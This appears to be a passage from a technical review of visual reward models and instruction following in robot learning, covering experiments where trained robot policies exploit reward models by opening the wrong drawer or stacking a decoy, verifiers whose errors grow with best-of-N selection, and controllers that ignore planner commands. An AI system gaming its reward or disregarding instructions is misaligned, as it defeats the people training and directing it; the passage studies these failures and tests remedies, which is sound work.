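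Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this greatly reduced the false positives. A higher threshold also rejects more real successes, but losing some was acceptable because they generated 500 videos for each task and imitated only those that passed. The threshold removes a false positive only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 or less. A model that treats "middle" as matching any drawer may give "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the upper one.

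### Recordings of a policy that will change

A fixed set of recordings is good at exposing errors that somebody has thought to include. To test the drawer task, a researcher could record three videos, one of the robot opening each drawer, and score every video against all three instructions. Only the three matching pairs should score high. If the video of the upper drawer gets a 5 for "open the middle drawer", the model is unfit for use in training.

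A good result is harder to interpret because training can make a rare error common, as with the any-drawer reward. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of attempts. In another 1%, the drawer stays closed but the arm blocks the camera's view of it, and the detector always accepts these attempts. The detector accepts 68% of real successes, as in Guo and colleagues' sample, and rejects all other failures. In each round of training, the robot learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in the same proportions.

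| Rounds of training | Real successes | Blocked views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 74% | 26% |
| 8 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |

Two out of three tests on 40 recordings from the original robot would contain no blocked views. The first round of training appears very successful, but afterwards the robot gets worse while the detector's acceptance rate keeps rising. False positives come to dominate because the detector misses some real successes. If it passed all of them, blocked views would stay at about 5%.

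Real training is more complicated than this, and a few rounds may do no harm. Guo and colleagues corrected their reward model only once, using attempts from the first round, and then used it for two rounds of training. The real robot's average success on their five tasks rose from 46% to 87%. In longer training, a developer can keep recording new attempts and have a person label some of them, especially those with the highest scores. If scores rose while the share of real successes fell, that would be a reason to stop.

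## Training experiments against visual reward models

Stopping training when scores rise and real successes fall is sensible, but it won't catch a policy that gets better at the task while getting worse in some other way. Luo and colleagues found such policies in experiments published in October 2026. They trained simulated robots on frozen visual reward models, which received only camera images. They counted successes using the simulator's record of the exact position of every drawer and cube, so errors in the reward models' scores couldn't affect the count.

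### Opening the middle drawer

In the main task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the robot achieves little.

The arm's controller is a *diffusion policy*, a network that refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements. After learning only from demonstrations, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 practice attempts per copy. Some copies received Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as their reward, and others received RoboReward-8B's score. A control group received the true completion, the distance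 the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

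With either reward model, the robot became better at the task and much more likely to open the wrong drawer. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. When the reward was true completion, the change ranged from −0.4 to 4.1 points, which could be chance. After three more runs of each kind, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with true completion (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6).

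The success rate overstates Robometer's results because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Success rose by about 10 points over Robometer's eight runs, but half of the increase came from attempts that also pulled out the upper drawer. Successes that left the upper drawer roughly in place rose by only 4.8 points for Robometer, compared with 10.8 for true completion.

The third row uses the training recipe that Liang and colleagues published with Robometer. It penalizes the robot for every step, adds the predicted progress to the reward, and ends the attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, this success test passed 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. It also passed the wrong-object failures sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Opening the upper drawer therefore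 reduced the robot's total step penalty.

### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues built a real cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each trained row combines three policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
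| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-object failures (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each completion policy did so in 3 to 5. This is good evidence that the habit carries over from simulation to hardware, but weaker evidence about other furniture, because the cabinet, the camera position and the drawers' starting positions all copied the simulation.

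### Why the reward model looked accurate

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average. Let $S$ be the successes, $W$ the wrong-object failures, $N$ the other failures and $F$ all failures together. If $\lambda$ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures, then

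$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}.$$

The identity holds because a failure drawn at random is a wrong-object failure with probability $\lambda$. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. The AUROC was 0.539 against the wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been 0.76.

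A second study had a similar result with another drawer layout and a starting policy that had already trained on both reward models. Over about 21,000 attempts from before and during training, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against wrong-object failures, so it tended to score the wrong drawer higher than the right one. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

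Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction and scored the same videos again to find out what the scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", the average score for every kind of attempt fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged only 0.60. RoboReward-8B also gave higher scores to the middle-drawer videos under that instruction, though by a small margin. So both models' scores depended very little on which drawer the instruction named.

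### How optimisation changes the mix of outcomes

A low AUROC against wrong-object failures explains why the reward model can't teach the difference between the drawers. It doesn't yet explain why the wrong drawer became more popular. For that, suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

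Here $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the rollout $\tau$. The *KL divergence* is zero if two policies produce all rollouts equally often and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Now define a new policy that multiplies the probability of each rollout by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

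Solving this for $\pi_0$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$ itself. When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. An outcome $c$ that started with share $p_0(c)$ then has the share

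$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar r_c$ is its mean score and $\bar r$ is the mean over all rollouts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the rollouts it competes with. It doesn't have to outscore success.

On the drawer task, the starting policy's successes had a mean score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The mean across all its attempts was 0.32, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The table applies the exact exponential weights to these figures, treating every attempt in a class as having the same score.

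| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace attempts in which the robot achieves nothing. One starts to replace the other only when few of those attempts are left, and the small advantage of 0.03 then determines which one grows. The real training runs resembled the upper rows. In the second study, Luo and colleagues compared attempts with the same random seeds before and after training on Robometer. Among attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

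The drawer training didn't use this exact penalty. It adjusted its learning rate to aim for a small KL divergence at each update, and it could produce movements that the starting policy never made. As a test, Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 original attempts by their scores until the mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points, and it rose by 10.0 over the eight runs. Wrong-object failures were predicted to rise by 7.2 points and rose by 10.2. For some other rewards, the predicted sizes were badly off, but every statistically clear change went in the predicted direction.

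Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. In the second study, wrong-object failures had already risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training, and the increase grew to 2.0 points after 20 rounds, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points at the same stages.

### When success falls as well

Real scores vary within each class, and under strong optimisation the highest ones matter most. If those belong to wrong-object failures, the last row of the table is reversed. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, in which the diffusion policy stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise sequences to start it from. In one run, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The 24 choices did include good ones, since training on true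 completion with the same set reached 54 successes and one wrong-object failure.

This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the true result got worse. The restricted experiments comprised 20 training runs. The researchers tested some of these with two different objects, which gave 29 results, and wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11. They rose in all five drawer runs on Robometer. In six drawer runs on LIV, an older model that compares an image with a sentence, neither wrong-object failures nor success clearly rose in any run.

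### Predicting the result by moving a cube

The stacking task tested the rule on cases where it predicts different results. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, stands nearby. Half of the demonstrations used to train the starting policy stacked the decoy, and the policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. When the policy stacks the decoy, it does so in place of a correct stack, so those two outcomes' scores should be compared.

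When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube stood there. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that the robot would learn to stack the decoy if the target stood in the first position, and the target if it stood in the second. They also tried a third arrangement, with the target in the first position and a decoy that was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Since the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, the average score was now higher for stacking the target.

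All three predictions held. In the arrangement expected to cause trouble, training against the reward model raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and correct stacks rose to 88% and 84%. With the same reward model, swapping two cubes determined whether the robot learned its task or learned to stack the decoy.

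### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so a developer can apply it before spending anything on training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

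In the experiments, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos. On the Franka recordings made before reinforcement learning, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, success | Mean score, all attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
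|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second study, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
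| Stacking, target first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

The check was right every time, although Luo and colleagues made the predictions for Robometer in the first and fourth rows after training. The check depends on judging which attempts compete with each other. In the last two rows, decoy stacks scored above the average of all attempts, so comparing against that average, which works for the drawers, would have given two false alarms. To avoid them, the developer first has to notice that this policy chooses by position.

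The size of the gap also poorly predicts the size of the effect. The drawer task had a gap of 0.29 and a rise of 11 points, while the stacking task had a gap of 0.12 and a rise of 49 points. The check also works only for failures that somebody thought to label.

### Taking away the credit for the wrong object

When a robot moves the wrong object, the attempt still scores well because something has visibly moved. To remove that credit in simulation, Luo and colleagues edited the video after each attempt. They restored the simulator to the moment of each of the eight video frames, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the edited video. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the edited video showed the arm pulling at nothing.

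With this *re-rendered reward*, wrong-object failures on the drawer task had a mean score of 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, so the check predicted that training would not increase them. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly the same changes as with true completion as the reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, correct stacks rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the Franka arm, the drawer policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

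Simpler repairs failed. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back still led to wrong-object failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction also failed, at least on the recordings, where the difference ranked the wrong drawer above the right one. Training with the reward withheld whenever an unnamed object moved cut drawer successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, it had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre.

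Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a list of the objects that the instruction names and a simulator that can save and restore its state. A policy can train this way in simulation and then move to a real robot, as these did, but a robot that learns on real hardware can't use the method. Re-rendering also doesn't discourage side effects, because a robot that opens both drawers gets the same reward as one that opens only the middle drawer.

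A developer with enough labelled attempts can do without the general reward model. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts and used its estimate of success as the reward in the second study. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures didn't increase. Multiplying the classifier's estimate by Robometer's score made no measurable difference.

All of this evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and one task on hardware. Each policy was trained for a single task and already chose the wrong object about as often as the right one. The formula multiplies the starting share of each outcome, so weak optimisation would have much less to amplify in a policy that almost never touches the wrong drawer.

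### Exploited rewards and weak rewards

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual rewards with true outcomes on a wider range of tasks, but did not count wrong-object failures separately. The researchers trained robots on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. The robots began with random movements, and their only reward was a model's estimate of progress. For each task, the researchers compared the model's highest estimate with the highest true reward. If the estimate was high and the true reward low, they counted the failure as reward hacking. If both were low, the estimates had been too flat or noisy to learn from.

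Robots trained on rewards from GPT-5 reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks, and robots trained on rewards from Gemini did so on 5. Most of their failures were reward hacking. SOLE-R1, the researchers' own model, describes what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Robots trained on its rewards reached 50% on 24 tasks, and their failures more often came from weak rewards. Because the comparison uses peak values, a brief false spike in reported progress can look like reward hacking even if the policy never learned to seek such spikes.

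When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos, reward hacking increased substantially, because scenes that merely looked close to the goal got inflated scores. Leaving out general training in spatial reasoning also increased it. Leaving out the written descriptions instead made the rewards flatter, and the robots learned less. *SRPO* (2025) reports a milder case of a weak reward, in which a VLA trained on progress scores from ImageBind, a general-purpose embedding model, improved quickly and then got stuck at around 85%.

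Exploitation of a visual reward model can be total. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used an unmodified VLM as a success detector for a simulated arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. Over five training runs, the detector reported more and more success, but the arm never completed the task. The detector often reported success too early, for instance when the gripper had only picked the object up.

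Their remedy changes only the instruction. They cut a few demonstrations off at every time step, which gives many clips of an unfinished task and some of a finished one. A second VLM sees the detector's mistakes on these clips and rewrites the instruction, and the system keeps a new version if it improves the following score:

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

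Because accepted clips have a tiny weight, the search will give up many true successes to avoid one false positive. For a task with a can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, while the detector's acceptance of finished clips fell from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did much better in simulation. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they succeeded about as often as policies trained on a hand-defined test of success. Some of the best instructions were inaccurate descriptions. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM identified it as red.

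Gumbsch and colleagues tuned the instructions on pieces of successful demonstrations. None of the clips shows a robot putting the lid on the wrong pot, for example, so the detector's lack of false positives applies only to unfinished attempts.

### Policies that exploited their rewards little

Training on a visual reward can go well when the reward model can detect the differences that matter. Liang and colleagues found that, on real hardware, a policy trained on Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object, the opposite of the drawer result. The objects may explain the difference. That robot had to move a bowl that looked different from the things around it, while the drawers in the other experiment differed mainly in position. Robometer also handled the blue decoy well. In the restricted stacking runs tested with that decoy, successes rose by between 31 and 41 out of 64, and wrong-object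 failures didn't clearly rise in any run.

Guo and colleagues' robot, which nearly doubled its success on whiteboard and block-stacking tasks, is another favourable case. Its policy imitated only the attempts that passed, which Guo and colleagues show approximates maximising reward under a KL penalty, so the rule about competing outcomes applies here too. But the reward model had learned from the policy's own failures, and the policy had little opportunity in two rounds to drift towards the reward model's remaining errors. A success rate alone wouldn't show whether the robot also stacked more blocks of the wrong colour.

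Selecting among a policy's proposed actions at test time carries a similar risk, even if the policy never changes. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a VLA propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time and a verifier pick the one it predicted would score highest. The verifier was a physics simulator to which they had deliberately added known errors. Over 60 test cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier.

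So on average a flawed verifier still helped a little, but in some cases it did harm. In one group of tasks that tested human safety, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% when the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect strongly, so it doesn't represent the whole set. In another analysis, more candidates were dangerous because the verifier judged some unsafe actions to be safe. Even when Khattar and colleagues allowed only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

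Choosing less greedily reduced the damage in some conditions. With one type of verifier error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when Khattar and colleagues picked candidates at random with exponential weights, as in the formula for $\pi_\beta$.

### Does accuracy on recordings predict learning?

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of the policy it trained. They concluded that accuracy on a fixed dataset is an effective guide to how well a robot will learn. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. On two tasks, with five runs each, the robot learned faster with the versions of Robometer that ranked recorded attempts better.

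Both groups counted successes and compared reward models of very different quality. Lee and colleagues' range started with a VLM that had not been trained to score robots. Across such a range, a robot learns almost nothing from a poor model and much more from a good one. The drawer experiment fits this pattern, since success rose with both reward models. Luo and colleagues instead compared two good reward models and counted one kind of failure, which couldn't occur in Lee and colleagues' single-object simulations.

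Accuracy on recordings is therefore useful for rejecting reward models that a policy can't learn anything from. It is much less useful for predicting what else a policy will learn from a good one, and those other behaviors can eventually reduce success too. Over eight drawer runs with each reward, success was 4.5 points lower with Robometer than with true completion (95% interval 1.2 to 7.8).

Measuring the AUROC against wrong-object failures separately would help, but even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that training makes them less common. For example, a reward model that gives every success 0.9, every wrong-object failure 0.6 and every other failure 0.1 would have an AUROC of 1 against both kinds of failure. With the starting shares from the drawer task and a penalty weight of 1, training would still raise wrong-object failures from 14% to 18% of attempts, because 0.6 is well above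 the average reward.

What a robot learns depends on how much credit it gets for handling the wrong object compared with doing nothing. RoboReward's conflicting labelling rules don't settle this, because they allow either a 1 or a 3 for such attempts. A reward model that always gave them a 3 could have no error on recordings labelled that way. A robot trained with that model, if it usually fails with a score of 1, would still learn to open the wrong drawer more often.

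## Experiments that alter a robot planner's instructions

A planner usually sends subgoals to a controller that has finished training, whereas a reward model is used while a policy is still learning. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups changed these subgoals to test whether controllers act on them. The robot arm often went to the same place it would have gone with the original subgoals.

### SayCan and the chance of success

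Early work on planners dealt with a different problem: language models proposed sensible steps that the robot couldn't perform. SayCan, the system in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), had a fixed list of skills and scored each one by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{skill's description}\mid\text{instruction}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds}\mid\text{current state}).$$

The usefulness score is the probability the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step. The controller estimates the chance of success, which it learned to do in training. The robot performs the skill with the highest product of these two numbers, then scores the list again.

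Suppose a user asks for the middle drawer while a chair blocks the bottom one. With the gripper from the earlier examples and some invented usefulness scores, the products are:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Open the upper drawer | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

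The robot opens the middle drawer, although the upper one is easier. But the same arithmetic can also lead the robot to override the user. If a vaguer request gives usefulness scores of 0.45 for the middle drawer and 0.40 for the upper one, the products are 0.27 and 0.36, and the robot opens the upper drawer because it is easier.

The product doesn't show whether the controller's behaviour matches the skill's description. Suppose the controller always opens the upper drawer when told to open the middle one, and it learned its success estimates from a test that accepted any open drawer. Its estimate for "open the middle drawer" is then 0.9, the product rises to 0.54, and the robot opens the wrong drawer. SayCan performed better with a better language model, but that wouldn't help here because the error is in the controller's estimate.

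### Short instructions for a VLA

A VLA accepts any sentence as input, so the planner no longer needs a list of skills. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) connects a VLM planner to π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. About once a second, and whenever the user speaks, the VLM uses the camera images and the user's request, perhaps for a vegetarian sandwich, to write a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". π0 receives this command, the images and the positions of the robot's joints, but not the user's request, so the word "vegetarian" can affect the arm only through the planner.

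Shi and colleagues kept this controller and changed the planner. They tested each version 20 times on each of three tasks: clearing a table, making sandwiches and collecting groceries. When an expert typed the commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the full system's failures came from its planner. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024, planned worse than the small VLM they had trained on their robot's skills. GPT-4o often lost track once the arm began to move, and once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle", even though its prompt listed commands that the controller could follow.

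The expert's results are encouraging, but the expert chose commands that seemed likely to work, so the results don't show what π0 does when a command conflicts with what the scene suggests. When π0 got the users' requests without a planner, it often fell back on its default behaviour of clearing away everything in sight.

### Erasing the target of a waypoint

Other planners send positions instead of sentences. Xie and colleagues' two-armed robot spent most of its time waiting for plans, and their paper, *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, also examines whether those plans had any effect. They adapted π0.5, the successor to π0, so that its VLM writes up to seven waypoints at a time. A smaller network, the action expert, turns each waypoint into at most 32 actions. The expert also receives the camera images and the user's instruction.

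Like the diffusion policy in the drawer experiments, the expert starts from random noise and refines it into a movement, so its output varies slightly even when its inputs stay the same. Xie and colleagues used this variation as a unit of measurement. Let $\pi(q,\varepsilon)$ be the actions that the expert produces for target position $q$ and noise $\varepsilon$. The *sensitivity* to a change $\delta$ in the target is

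$$S = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi(q+\delta,\varepsilon)-\pi(q,\varepsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi(q,\varepsilon')-\pi(q,\varepsilon)\rVert}.$$

Sensitivity is the change in the actions when only the target changes, divided by the change when only the noise changes. At 100%, changing the target affects the actions as much as drawing new noise does.

The *utility* of the targets is the success rate with the plan intact minus the success rate with every target erased. The researchers erased a target by replacing it with the arm's position at the start of that movement, so the target required no movement.

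The tests used the long tasks in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. Erasing the targets changed the actions only 0.6% as much as new noise did. It had no effect on the success rate, which was 91.0% over 500 attempts, so the utility was zero. The expert did respond to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions 281% as much as new noise did, and swapping the user's instruction changed them 158% as much. Adding four steps to the duration, another part of the waypoint, changed them 19% as much.

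The expert could get the user's goal from the instruction, so the goal wasn't lost in this experiment and the planner's targets were redundant. The targets would matter if the planner had information that the expert couldn't get elsewhere, for example that the arm should go around a glass. Xie and colleagues trained the planner and the expert together, so separate training can't explain the result.

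### Why training allows a controller to ignore the plan

If the images already determine the right action, a controller can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without reading anything. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with information theory. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$I(a;\ell\mid v) \;\le\; H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the action and the instruction reveal about each other once the image is known. The *entropy* $H(\ell\mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction is given only the image. The gap between the two sides is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the action is also known, and it can't be negative.

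If demonstrators opened each of the three drawers equally often from the same starting image, the entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If they opened the upper drawer 19 times out of 20 and the middle one the remaining time, it is 0.29 bits. If they always opened the upper drawer, it is zero, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that the instruction matters. The same reasoning applies to waypoints if $\ell$ is the target position and $v$ is everything else the controller receives.

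Lian and colleagues tested the idea by training a VLA with the instructions hidden. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, instead removed the instructions from three VLAs that had been trained with them. The table gives success rates on the four parts of LIBERO.

| Part of LIBERO | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instructions removed | π0, instructions removed | π0.5, instructions removed |
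|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

With instructions, all of these systems succeeded in at least 85% of attempts on every part. The Goal tasks differ because they share one scene, where the robot might have to put a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. In the other parts, the robot can tell the task from the scene alone, so a high score on them is no evidence that it follows instructions.

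Lian and colleagues conclude that data of this kind prevent a model from learning to use the instruction. That is too strong, because the inequality describes the demonstrations and doesn't determine what a particular network learns from them. π0 lost most of its success without instructions, even in scenes where a controller could have succeeded using images alone, though a missing instruction is also an unusual input, which may have caused some of the loss. The inequality does show that training on such data won't correct a controller that ignores the instruction.

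Their remedy changes the training objective. The VLM processes each training example twice, once with the instruction hidden from the part that prepares the actions and once with it visible. The objective rewards action representations that help predict the instruction better than the image alone does. On a real arm with four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, success rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts. They counted only successes, so some of the improvement may come from better grasping rather than picking the right vegetable more often.

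### A goal that replaces the camera

Xie and colleagues first tried to make the expert use the waypoint by feeding the target directly into every layer of the network, expressed as the displacement from the arm's current position. The expert's sensitivity to erasing the target rose to 348%, but success on the long tasks fell to 15%, compared with 92.2% for the same planner with the ordinary connection.

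The cause was another shortcut. In a demonstration, the displacement almost exactly equals the sum of the movements that the expert has to predict. If the hand is 12 cm from the target and has 12 steps to get there, the expert can fit the demonstration well by predicting 1 cm per step, without using the images. But when the robot acts on its own, it needs the camera to correct small errors as it goes. The expert's response to a changed image had fallen to 27% of its previous level, and in every failure the robot ran out of time.

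Their repair keeps the direct connection but makes the target less useful as a substitute for the images:

- The connection is open only in the early stages of refining the noise, which set the rough direction of the movement. It closes for the final stages, where the expert has to rely on what the camera shows.
- In training, they add random noise to the target while leaving the correct actions unchanged, so the displacement no longer gives the answer exactly.
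- In 15% of training cases, they replace the target with a placeholder, so the expert also learns to work without one.

| Controller | Sensitivity to erased target | Response to images, relative to the ordinary controller | Success | Success with targets erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Target fed in directly | 348% | 27% | 15% | about 1% |
| Repaired | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

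Erasing the waypoints now lowers the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, though the robot still completes most tasks without them. Average success over all four parts of LIBERO rose from 95.85% to 98.45%. The researchers trained each version only once, so it is hard to know how much of the gain another training run would reproduce. On the real two-armed robot, the repaired version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the unrepaired one in 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

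The failed version shows why a controller can be highly sensitive to an instruction without obeying it. Sensitivity measures only the size of a change in the actions, not its direction. If a planner changes "middle" to "bottom" and the arm switches from the middle drawer to the upper one, the controller is highly sensitive to the word but still wrong. Utility doesn't establish obedience either, because erasing the targets from a plan doesn't give the robot a different instruction to follow. To test obedience, a researcher has to give the robot a different instruction and check whether it follows it.

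### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues did this with 50 new tasks in LIBERO's existing scenes. Each task was feasible, but the VLAs had seen few or no demonstrations of it in that scene. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the new task, and whether it completed the old task from training instead.

| Controller | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
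|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three controllers succeed in over 94% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks. In most of the failures here, the robot competently did something nobody had asked for.

The habit also appears on real robots. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a Franka arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. One scene had three identical white cups in a row, and the usual task used the middle one. The gripper touched the correct cup in only 2 of 10 trials when the instruction named the left cup and only 3 of 10 when it named the right.

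Their remedy compares two predictions, one made with the instruction and one made from the images alone, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{image}}).$$

Suppose the images alone would move the hand 10 cm up, towards the upper drawer, and the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. With $\omega = 1.5$, the hand moves up only 1 cm. In tests on π0.5, this setting raised completion of the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% but cut completion of the old ones from 60.9% to 36.2%. Larger values of $\omega$ make the movements less accurate. If the controller ignores the words completely, its predictions with and without the instruction are identical, so there is no difference to exaggerate.

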